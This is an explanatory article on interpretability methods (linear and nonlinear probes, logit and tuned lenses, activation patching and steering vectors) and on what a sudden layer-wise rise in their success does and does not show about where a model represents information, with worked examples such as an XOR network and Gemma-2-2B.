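# What a Layer-wise Jump in Steering or Patching Success Shows About When a Model Knows Something

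## What a layer-wise success curve measures

A layer-wise success curve plots how often, or how strongly, an intervention at each layer of a neural network changes the network's output as intended. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, use these curves to find where in a network a piece of information matters. They pick a variable, such as the country that completes a sentence or the object in a picture. They then alter the network's internal state at one layer, record the output, and repeat the test separately for each layer. Many curves stay near zero for half the network or more and then climb within a few layers. Whether the climb marks the point at which the model first knows the information depends on what the plotted number measures, which differs considerably between tools.

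### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or blocks. At each token position, layer l changes the vector by adding to it:

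h_l = h_(l-1) + block_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, h_0 is the token's starting vector (its embedding), and block_l is whatever layer l computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Because layers only add, a contribution stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain components do this.

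A block consists of attention, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. So a fact that enters at the first word can affect a prediction at the last word only if attention carries it there, and anyone who intervenes has to choose a position as well as a layer. After the final layer L, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top guess for the next token.

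The prompt "Paris is the capital of", whose correct next token is "France", illustrates how these tools work. It comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, in which Billa (2026) ran several of them layer by layer on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers (numbered 0 to 25) and 2,304 numbers in each vector. The model predicts the next token from the vector at "of", and layer 22 is a convenient place to examine that vector.

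To apply a transformer to images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut a picture into square patches, projected each patch to a vector and fed the sequence to a nearly unmodified transformer. In front of the patches they put one extra learned vector, the class token or CLS, which corresponds to no part of the picture. A classification head computes the label from the state of CLS after the last layer. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16-pixel patches becomes 196 patch tokens and one CLS token. The update rule is the same as in a language model, so the experiments carry over, with CLS in place of the last word and the classification head in place of the unembedding.

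### Reading a layer

The 2,304 numbers at "of" can't be interpreted by looking at them. One way to find out what information they contain is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activation at one layer. A linear probe computes softmax(W·h_l + b), which takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each possible answer and converts the results to probabilities. For the Paris prompt, a researcher would collect many prompts about capitals, label each with its country, and fit W and b on most of them without changing the model. The researcher would then check whether the probe picks France for the Paris vector, which was left out of training. The probe's accuracy on such held-out prompts is its score for layer 22. Training a new probe at every other layer gives the rest of the curve.

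The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reported that classes became steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. The paper explains this rise as an indirect consequence of training, which forces the classes to be linearly separable at the last layer. This explanation is a reason to be cautious about reading meaning into a rising curve.

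A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activation and the answer, so it can pick up information that no weighted sum of the activation's entries reveals. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) used probes with a single hidden layer of 512 units on image classifiers and got better accuracy than with linear probes on two standard image datasets, most clearly at the third-to-last layer. However, a strong enough probe may compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activation. For that reason, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used linear probes for its main results. Neither kind of probe shows whether the model itself depends on what the probe finds, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

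The logit lens dispenses with training. It applies the model's own last step early:

logit lens(h_l) = W_U · norm(h_l)

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, using the 48-layer version of GPT-2. Very early layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses, which the layers after them refined. Some answers appeared very late. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers, although the word had already appeared in the prompt. The blogger also warns that the lens shows only some of what the activations contain.

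The Paris prompt passes the lens test at layer 22 only if "France" outscores every other entry in a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A random guess would almost never pass. Layer 22 is the first layer at which more than 10% of Billa's 564 geography prompts pass.

Why the lens can miss things is easiest to see from what it leaves out. The model's true output depends on h_l plus the contributions of all the layers still to come, and the lens sets those contributions to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed how badly this can go. In two of the models they examined, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess was often just the input token, in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens inserts a learned correction for each layer:

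tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l·h_l + b_l)

The tuned lens fits a matrix A_l and a vector b_l to match the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. It is therefore trained to predict the model's output, right or wrong, whereas a probe is trained to predict the true label. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens produced interpretable output before layer 21, while the plain lens did not. A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect over a thousand prompts. Its readouts are still noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

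### Copying into a layer

Unlike probes and lenses, activation patching changes the model's computation. It replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs. In the clean run, the model gets "Paris is the capital of" and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it gets a prompt that differs only in the respect of interest, such as "Rome is the capital of". The patched run repeats the Rome prompt, but at layer 22 the researcher replaces the vector at "of" with the stored one from the Paris run. Layers 23 to 25 then run as usual. If the model now answers "France", the copied vector was enough to produce the Paris answer.

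To grade the result, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy", on a normalised scale:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run. Recovery is then (1 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. Some researchers count flipped answers instead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both measures but favours the logit difference.

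Activations can also be copied from the Rome run into the Paris run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this noising, and they call copying from the Paris run into the Rome run denoising. They stress that the two are not symmetric, since denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They also stress that a late patch carries the results of earlier layers. The vector copied at layer 22 comes from a run in which every earlier layer had already processed Paris, so a success there does not mean that layer 22 did the relevant computation.

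A patching curve for whole residual-stream vectors at "of" has to rise from 0 to 1 in any model that answers the two prompts differently. Before the first layer, the vector at "of" is identical in the Paris and Rome runs because the word and its position are the same, so copying it changes nothing and recovery is exactly 0. After the last layer, the prediction depends on that vector alone, so recovery is exactly 1. By similar reasoning, the curve at the first word, where the prompts differ, has to fall from 1 to 0. Only the location and steepness of the rise therefore count as findings.

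### Adding to a layer

Steering leaves the original activation in place and adds a fixed vector to it. The usual recipe takes the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it, which makes a difference-of-means vector:

d_l = mean of h_l over target prompts − mean of h_l over other prompts

h_l (steered) = h_l + α·d_l

The strength coefficient α scales the steering vector and can affect the result considerably. To steer the Paris prompt toward Italy at layer 22, a researcher would average the layer-22 vectors at the last position over prompts whose answer is "Italy", subtract the average over prompts with other answers, and add the difference, multiplied by α, to the vector at "of". A patch removes whatever pointed to France, but steering leaves it in place, so the added vector has to outweigh it.

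Earlier work by Turner and colleagues took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged this difference over many pairs. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives the same formula but criticizes it because the added vector is the same whether or not the model already tended to behave as the researcher wants, so a given α does not determine the resulting behaviour.

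Billa tested a variant of the Paris example on Gemma-2-2B, using 20 prompts whose answer is "London" and 20 whose answer is "Paris". Steering the London prompts toward Paris at layer 13, the middle of the network and a common default, did not change a word of the completions. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, steering had no effect at layer 8 but cleanly redirected the completions at layer 13.

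In a full steering sweep, the researcher computes a separate vector for each layer and injects it at that layer, one layer per run. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) did this for refusal of harmful requests in three sizes of Llama 2, adding the vector at every token position. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) added it only at the last position, at each step of generation, and scored each layer by the change in the probability of the desired answer. Others use the change in logit difference. Either way, averaging over many prompts gives one number per layer. Unlike a patching curve, a steering curve has no guaranteed final value and may stay flat through the last layer.

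### Onset, peak and decline

Billa's figures for 831 small sums such as "2 + 5 =" clearly show the shape that people interpret. They give the share of prompts for which the logit lens on Gemma-2-2B ranks the right answer first at each layer. The share is zero at every layer before 18.

| Layer | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.264 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 0.643 | 0.573 |

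This is a readout curve, since it was made without intervening on the model, but the same terms apply to patching and steering curves. The onset is the first layer at which a curve passes a stated threshold. Billa sets the threshold for the lens at 0.1, because quirks of the unembedding alone can produce scores of 1 to 3%. That puts the onset at layer 21, and a threshold of 0.5 would put it at layer 22. The choice of threshold hardly matters on a curve this steep, but it could move the onset by many layers on a gradual one.

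The peak is the layer with the highest score, here layer 23. Billa also steered at all 26 layers, pushing other sums toward the answer "9", and the effect was again strongest at layer 23. People who want to steer a model care mostly about the peak, but it can change. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, used an automatic score to choose the best layer, then chose again after slightly rewording the prompts without changing their meaning. The chosen layer shifted by up to 17 layers.

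Many curves decline after the peak. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* found that probe accuracy for viewpoint rotation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28. A decline could mean that the model has finished using the information and is preparing its output, but it can also come from the measurement method. After the last layer, the lens should by definition return the model's own answer, yet Gemma-2-2B gets 65.7% of these sums right and the final lens accuracy in the table is 57.3%. Billa traced similar final-layer drops in the Qwen and Pythia models to a mismatch in normalisation. The tuned lens did not remove the drop in Gemma, where the cause is unsettled.

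It helps to write out what a steering curve averages. If rest_l stands for all the layers after l together with the unembedding, the score at layer l is

success(l) = average over prompts of the change in output when rest_l receives h_l + α·d_l in place of h_l

Moving from one layer to the next changes everything on the right-hand side except α. The activation h_l has had one more layer of processing. The vector d_l comes from different activations, and may be longer or point in a different direction. And rest_l is one layer shorter, so fewer layers remain that could undo the edit or make use of it. A jump in the curve may come from any or several of these changes, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

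Suppose, then, that steering toward some answer fails at every layer up to 17 and works from layer 21 on. What happened in between?

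## What it can mean for a model to know something at a layer

The tempting answer is that the model worked the answer out in between: up to layer 17 it did not know the answer, and by layer 21 it did. Written out, the argument is:

1. If a layer represented the information, this intervention would succeed there.
2. The intervention fails at every layer before k and succeeds at k.
3. So the model first represents the information at layer k.

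Premise 2 is an observation, and little besides its threshold is open to dispute. The argument depends mainly on Premise 1, which is needed to infer from a failed edit that the information is missing, and the curve contains no evidence for that premise.

Even with premise 1, the argument only rules out the layers before k. To conclude that layer k represents the information, we must also assume the converse, that the intervention succeeds only where the information is. Neuroscience gives a reason to distrust this assumption. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to it recover. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect does not show what the region itself does.

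There is also the word "represents". It can mean at least five things, and each can give a different curve over the layers.

### Present

A variable y is present in an activation if some function, however complex, recovers it from the activation. In this sense, later layers can't hold anything that earlier layers lack. Let H_l be the full state after layer l, meaning the vectors at all token positions. Each layer computes its output from the previous state alone, so H_(l+1) = g(H_l) for some function g. If a function f recovers y from H_(l+1), then f(g(H_l)) recovers y from H_l.

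The general form of this is the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(y; H) measures how much knowing H reduces the uncertainty about y, and processing can never increase it:

I(y; input) ≥ I(y; H_0) ≥ I(y; H_1) ≥ … ≥ I(y; H_L)

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) writes out this chain for successive layers. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) uses the same reasoning for robot-control models to prove that a group of layers together holds no more information than its earliest layer.

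For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", this means that "France" is already present in the embeddings, since a function that looks up capitals could return it from "Paris". The model's eventual answer, right or wrong, is also present there, because the network itself computes that answer from the embeddings. Layer 21 therefore does not create information about the input.

The inequality holds for the full state, but a single token position can gain information, as the vector at "of" does when attention brings in information about the country. But in a left-to-right language model, the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, so later tokens cannot affect the vector at "Paris".

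Information about the input does not get lost on the way through the layers either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard left-to-right transformers, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. Since the model computes that last vector from the full state at any layer, the full states must differ too. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and the result can fail under deliberate choices such as quantisation (rounding the numbers). In billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered exact prompts from the states at a single layer by going through the prompt from left to right and trying vocabulary tokens at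 each position until one reproduced the observed vector.

So for any variable that the input determines, the amount of information in the full state stays at its maximum from the first layer to the last. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out what this means for probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If every sentence gets its own set of vectors, then BERT, an early language model from Google, holds exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. A probe that improves with depth is then finding the same information more easily. Their measurements also show that the amount of information can differ from how easily a probe extracts it. In six of eleven languages, a neural probe tagged parts of speech slightly worse from BERT's vectors than from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context.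 In theory this cannot happen, because BERT's vectors determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to the difficulty of training probes on finite data, and concluded that the field needed a proper definition of ease of extraction.

Writing to a model's activations without restrictions is as uninformative as reading from them without restrictions. If a researcher copies the vectors at all positions in any one layer from the Paris run into the Rome run, the model answers "France", even if that layer is the embeddings. A jump can appear only if the researcher limits the tool to one position, one kind of probe or one added vector.

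### Usable information

One definition of ease had just appeared. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix in advance a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use, and ask how much those predictors gain from seeing the activation h:

H_V(y | h) = the lowest average of −log p(y | h) that any predictor in V achieves

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

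Here H_V(y) is the same quantity without access to h, and I_V is called V-information. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a suitable kind, I_V equals, up to a constant factor, R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

Their example is an intercepted message in code. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but its V-information is close to zero for a reader who can't break it. Decrypting the message raises the V-information considerably without adding any mutual information. Computation can therefore create usable information, so a rising curve over layers can mean that the layers are putting information into a form that a limited reader can use.

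The result then describes a layer and a reader together, so two readers can give different onsets on the same activations. Using the rest of the network as the reader makes the model's answer usable at every layer, because the remaining layers always compute it. Researchers mostly choose linear readers, which take little compute and are unlikely to give misleading results. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for removing a concept from activations, states that if no predictor in a class V beats a constant guess at a variable, the model can't use that variable either, at least if V is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors don't meet this condition, because later layers can do more than they can.

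### Linearly readable

A variable is linearly readable at a layer if a linear probe recovers it on held-out data to within some tolerated error. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) therefore defines decodability relative to a representation, a family of readouts and a tolerated error ε. The variable is decodable if some readout in the family has an expected error below ε.

They contrast this with encoding, which requires only some mutual information, and give a small example of the difference. If M is normally distributed with mean zero and the representation keeps only M², the sign of M is lost. The representation still carries a good deal of information about M, but no readout can predict M with lower expected squared error than always guessing zero. Under the stricter definition used here, M² contains the size of M but not M itself.

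A probe may also fail because the researcher had too little data. Su and Zhang looked for a drone's radial velocity in the features of video classifiers and found a correlation of 0.08. They calculated that their sample was large enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the result is very weak evidence that the features lack this information.

A successful probe can mislead as well. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They wanted to know whether its activations contain task progress, which they define as the fraction of the task's time still remaining. For a feature with true value ζ and a linear probe φ(h) = w·h + b, they define the probe's risk on a dataset D as

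R(φ; D) = average over D of loss(φ(h), ζ)

A feature is weakly decodable if a probe for it has low risk on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also has low risk on inputs altered to change the feature's true value.

A probe at layer 0 of the model's language backbone predicted progress with an R² of 0.95. But when the researchers changed the object in the instruction, asking for an apple while the robot was fetching a pear, the prediction barely changed, even though the robot was no longer making progress on the instructed task. The probe had apparently relied only on the images. A probe trained at layer 10 with swapped instructions, all labelled as zero progress (an approximation), did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. So progress was readable at layer 0 in the weak sense, but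 the probe that read it failed the strong test.

### Output-aligned

A variable is output-aligned if it lies along directions that the model's output projection maps to the right tokens. The logit lens tests for this. It is a stricter test than a linear probe, because a probe's directions are learned from data, while the lens uses the model's own output matrix. In Gemma-2-2B, where steering worked only in late layers, Billa found that a nonlinear probe could recover facts many layers before the lens could.

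When even the nonlinear probe fails, Billa describes the concept as not yet represented in the residual stream and expects no steering method to work at that layer. By the data-processing inequality, the concept can be absent from the last position, where the probe was applied, but not from the full state across all positions.

### Linearly editable

A variable is linearly editable at a layer if adding a vector there changes the output as a real change in the variable would. Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this into a number. Take an input and an altered version of it, for which the feature has the value ζ′ instead of ζ. Shift the activation along the probe's direction until the probe's prediction has changed by the right amount:

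h (steered) = h + ((ζ′ − ζ) / ‖w‖²)·w

Then compare what the model does with what it does on the altered input:

R_S = average of d(π(h steered), π(h′))

Here h′ is the activation on the altered input, π gives the model's distribution over actions, and d measures how far apart two distributions are. R_S is the steerability risk. A low value means the edit reproduces the behaviour that a real change to the input would have caused. Most steering curves use a looser standard, such as a rise in the probability of the target word. A vector that makes a model repeat "Paris" until it reaches its output limit would score well on that measure despite having a high steerability risk.

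Task progress failed the steering test. When Bhardwaj and colleagues injected a shift of 0.2 at layer 0, the probes at all later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions stayed far from those of the later stage of the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but note that they tried only one direction, one layer and one strength. The direction may have been a poor choice, because it came from the layer-0 probe, which had already failed to respond to the instruction.

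Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a similar pair of properties for robot models. A feature is observable at a layer if a single map, from a chosen class, recovers it for every input, and controllable if a single map brings it into a target range for every input. Requiring one map for all inputs excludes edits tailored to each input. The paper describes the two properties as independent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) supports this in language models, reporting tasks that an added vector could induce although the logit lens could hardly decode them.

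### Used

A model uses a value at a certain place if later computation takes the value as input and changes when the value changes. Su and Zhang define use for a whole classifier, which uses M if intervening to set M to different values changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. In their counterexample, a representation holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe can read M perfectly, even though changing M has no effect on the output.

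For layer-wise curves, the definition has to specify a location. Suppose a layer holds two copies of M and later layers read only one of them. Setting M itself changes both copies, so the model counts as using M. But a probe may well have found the unread copy, and an edit to that copy will fail. Similarly, Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers could decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

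*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes forming a representation from using it. Some philosophers count something as a representation only if the system uses it. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for activations to represent a variable: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. The 2025 paper drops the third condition and keeps something close to the other two. Under either set of conditions, a probe's accuracy is not enough to show that a model represents a variable.

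Bhardwaj and colleagues treat steerability as a test of whether the model uses a signal in its decisions. Successful steering would be fairly good evidence that it does, but failed steering is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the vector may have been the wrong one.

### A two-layer example

A network small enough to check by hand keeps these notions apart. Its input is two bits, a and b, and its task is to output y = a XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Layer 1 holds the vector (a, b). Layer 2 holds (a, b, y), and the network answers 1 if the third number is above 0.5. Layer 2 computes y as

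y = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.

At layer 1, the inputs with y = 0 are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the inputs with y = 1 are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so the difference-of-means vector is zero and steering with it does nothing at any strength. No linear probe can classify all four inputs correctly, though some get three right. For example, the rule "a + b is above 0.5" is wrong only for (1, 1).

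Both tools fail because the classes have equal means. *LEACE* proves that the classes have equal means if and only if no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss, the kind researchers normally use to train probes. A zero steering vector and a useless linear probe are therefore the same finding. The threshold that gets three cases right doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about another measure, how well a score ranks the examples. It adds that when the means are equal, a probe trained to the optimum with the usual logistic loss gives every input the same score.

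No other fixed vector would work either, because it would have to raise a + b to turn (0, 0) into a case with y = 1 and lower a + b to do the same for (1, 1). A full patch does work, since copying (0, 1) from one run into a run on (1, 1) makes layer 2 compute 1.

At layer 2 the class means are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 1). The steering vector is their difference, (0, 0, 1), and adding it turns every 0 into a 1. The mutual information with y is one bit at both layers, while the V-information for linear predictors rises from zero to one bit at layer 2.

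| Is y … | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| present? | yes | yes |
| linearly readable? | no | yes |
| output-aligned? | no | yes |
| linearly editable? | no | yes |
| used? | yes, through a and b | yes |

The steering curve jumps from 0% to 100%, and the patching curve stays at 100% throughout. Premise 1 is false at layer 1 if "represented" means present or used.

The jump doesn't show whether layer 2 computes y for the first time or decodes a y that the network already had. In the XOR network, layer 2 computes y from a and b, so it is reasonable to say that the network didn't know y at layer 1 and that the jump marks the right layer. But a second network could receive y directly, along with a random bit b, and store y in scrambled form at layer 1 as a = y XOR b. Its layer 1 would also hold (a, b), with the same four vectors, and its layer 2 would unscramble y. Every curve would be the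 same, even though the second network had y from the start.

The converse of premise 1 also fails. In a real residual stream all the slots exist from the beginning, so layer 1 would hold (a, b, 0), and the third slot would stay 0 until layer 2 adds y. Taking the vector (0, 0, 1) from layer 2 and adding it at layer 1 will turn every 0 into a 1, even though the network has not yet computed y.

### Ways for premise 1 to fail

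A layer can hold information in one of these senses while an intervention there fails, for several reasons:

- The intervention is a bad one. The vector may be too short or come from too few examples, or the threshold may be too high.
- The layer holds the information in a form that adding a vector can't change, as in the XOR network.
- The information is spread over many directions, and the vector changes only a few of them.
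- The information is at a token position that the researcher did not edit.
- Later layers undo the edit. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers switch off attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.
- Later layers read another copy of the value, or other parts of the network had already picked it up before the edit.

Several of these can apply at once. To show that a jump at layer k marks the information's first appearance, one has to rule them out for the layers before k and say in which sense the information appeared.

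### Layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B

Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that takes images and text and has 36 decoder layers. Zhou gave the model seven types of question about small artificial pictures of coloured shapes, such as counting, comparing and completing a pattern. At each layer, Zhou averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe to identify the question type. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

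| Layers | 0–5 | 6–11 | 12–17 | 21 | 22–23 | 24–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 34.1% | 58.6% | 85.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.5% |

Zhou steered the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Doubling the strength of task-related directions at layer 21 raised the share of correct answers by 1.0 percentage points on the training questions and 0.4 on the test questions. Interventions at layer 10 lowered the share by about 16 points at most of the strengths tested. Zhou reads this as a phase transition, with visual reasoning emerging and peaking at layer 21, and hypothesizes that by then the model has turned the scene into concepts it can manipulate.

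The probe results fit a gradual change better than a sudden one. Accuracy was already about 85% at layers 12 to 17, six times the rate of guessing, and the two largest gains came before layer 18. The paper's text makes the rise sound steeper than it was by putting layers 0 to 11 below 40%, although its own table has 58.6% for layers 6 to 11. The type of question was also plain from the wording from the start, since "How many" nearly always means counting. The low scores in early layers show only that a linear probe could not reliably extract the question type from an average over all tokens, many of which represent parts of the image.

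The probe and the steering test also measure different things. The probe predicts the question type, while the steering score counts correct answers, and a model can recognise a counting question but still miscount.

The failure at layer 10 may have little to do with what the model represents there. In Zhou's formula, a strength of 1.0 leaves the activation unchanged. But accuracy at layer 10 still fell by 16 points at that setting, so something other than the strength of the chosen directions must have caused the drop. One possible cause is that the autoencoder fits layer 10 badly. Zhou trained it on activations from layer 21 and reports using the same one for all interventions.

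The best evidence for layer 21 comes from a different experiment, in which Zhou set the chosen directions to zero at that layer and 57% of the model's answers changed. This is good reason to think that later layers use those directions at layer 21, but it doesn't show how much earlier the information was there.

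## Whether the jump is in the model or in the measurement

Zhou's layer-10 result was at least partly a product of the method. A jump may also come from the scoring, averaging, a bug, or edits that are too weak at some layers and too strong at others.

### Steps that come from the metric

Suppose a researcher steers a 24-layer model toward a target token, one layer per run, and each later layer brings the target half a logit closer to its only serious competitor. The final gap between the two, after steering at layer l, is

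g_l = target logit − competitor logit = 0.5·l − 8.25

If no other token matters, the target's probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−g_l)). Top-1 success is 1 if the gap is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Layer | 1 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −7.75 | −4.25 | −2.25 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| Probability | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.223 | 0.438 | 0.562 | 0.679 | 0.852 | 0.977 |
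| Top-1 success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between layers 16 and 17, the gap closes by 0.5 logits, as it does at every other layer, but success goes from 0 to 1. Probability changes more gradually, but it also obscures the steady change in the gap. From layer 1 to layer 8, the gap closes by 3.5 logits and the probability rises by about 1 percentage point, while from layer 14 to layer 18, the gap closes by only 2 logits and the probability rises by 46 points.

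Heimersheim and Nanda show the same thing in a real model. They plot several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit passes those of the last competing tokens. The answer's probability jumps around layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there. They trust the logit difference most because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream.

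The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch only damages the model. In the Paris and Rome example, it was +6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that scrambles the model until it gives equal scores to "France" and "Italy" brings the difference to 0. Recovery is then (0 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 0.4, although the patch carried no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each answer separately.

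### The same dispute about emergent abilities

Researchers have already debated whether jumps in performance with model size come from the model or the measurement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected cases in which performance seemed to jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. They found mostly smooth curves when they used continuous metrics.

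Exact-match scoring can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.59. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form for a hard threshold, where a hidden score rises smoothly but the benchmark result depends only on whether that score has passed a cutoff. The argument applies equally well to changes across layers and changes in model size.

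*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both metrics began to improve at the same training loss as accuracy did, so a hard cutoff was not the whole cause of the jump. However, both are still nonlinear in the logits and can bend like the probability row in the table.

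*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) avoids most of that problem. It compares models trained from different random seeds on addition and scores each by its largest loss on any single token. The scores still fall into separate clusters, so thresholding alone cannot explain the split. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

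This is easy to check for a layer-wise curve because the researcher already has the logits. If the logit difference rises slowly for sixteen layers and then jumps by several logits at the next, the scoring did not create the jump. If it rises steadily throughout, the layer where success begins mostly reflects how far behind the target started.

### How strong the same edit is at different layers

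A steering vector's effect depends on its size relative to the activation it joins:

relative strength = α·‖d_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

*Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation norms grew exponentially with depth in every model it tested. A vector of length 10 is half as long as an early activation of length 20 but only 5% as long as a late activation of length 200. A fixed-length vector is therefore a stronger edit, relative to the activation, in early layers. This may make success fall with depth, but success can also jump upward if the edit is strong enough to wreck the output in early layers but not in later ones. A raw difference-of-means vector has a different length at each layer, so its relative strength may rise or fall with depth.

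Norm-relative scaling sets the strength as a fraction c of the activation's own length:

h_l (steered) = h_l + c·‖h_l‖·d_l / ‖d_l‖

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this formula and tries values of c from 0 to 1. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps the raw coefficient but also reports the relative strength, and warns that giving all vectors within a layer the same length does not make coefficients comparable across layers. Activation norms may differ even more between models than between layers. At the layers steered in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the average norm was about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A vector of length 100 would be about 6% as long as the average activation in the Qwen model and nearly three times as long in the Llama model.

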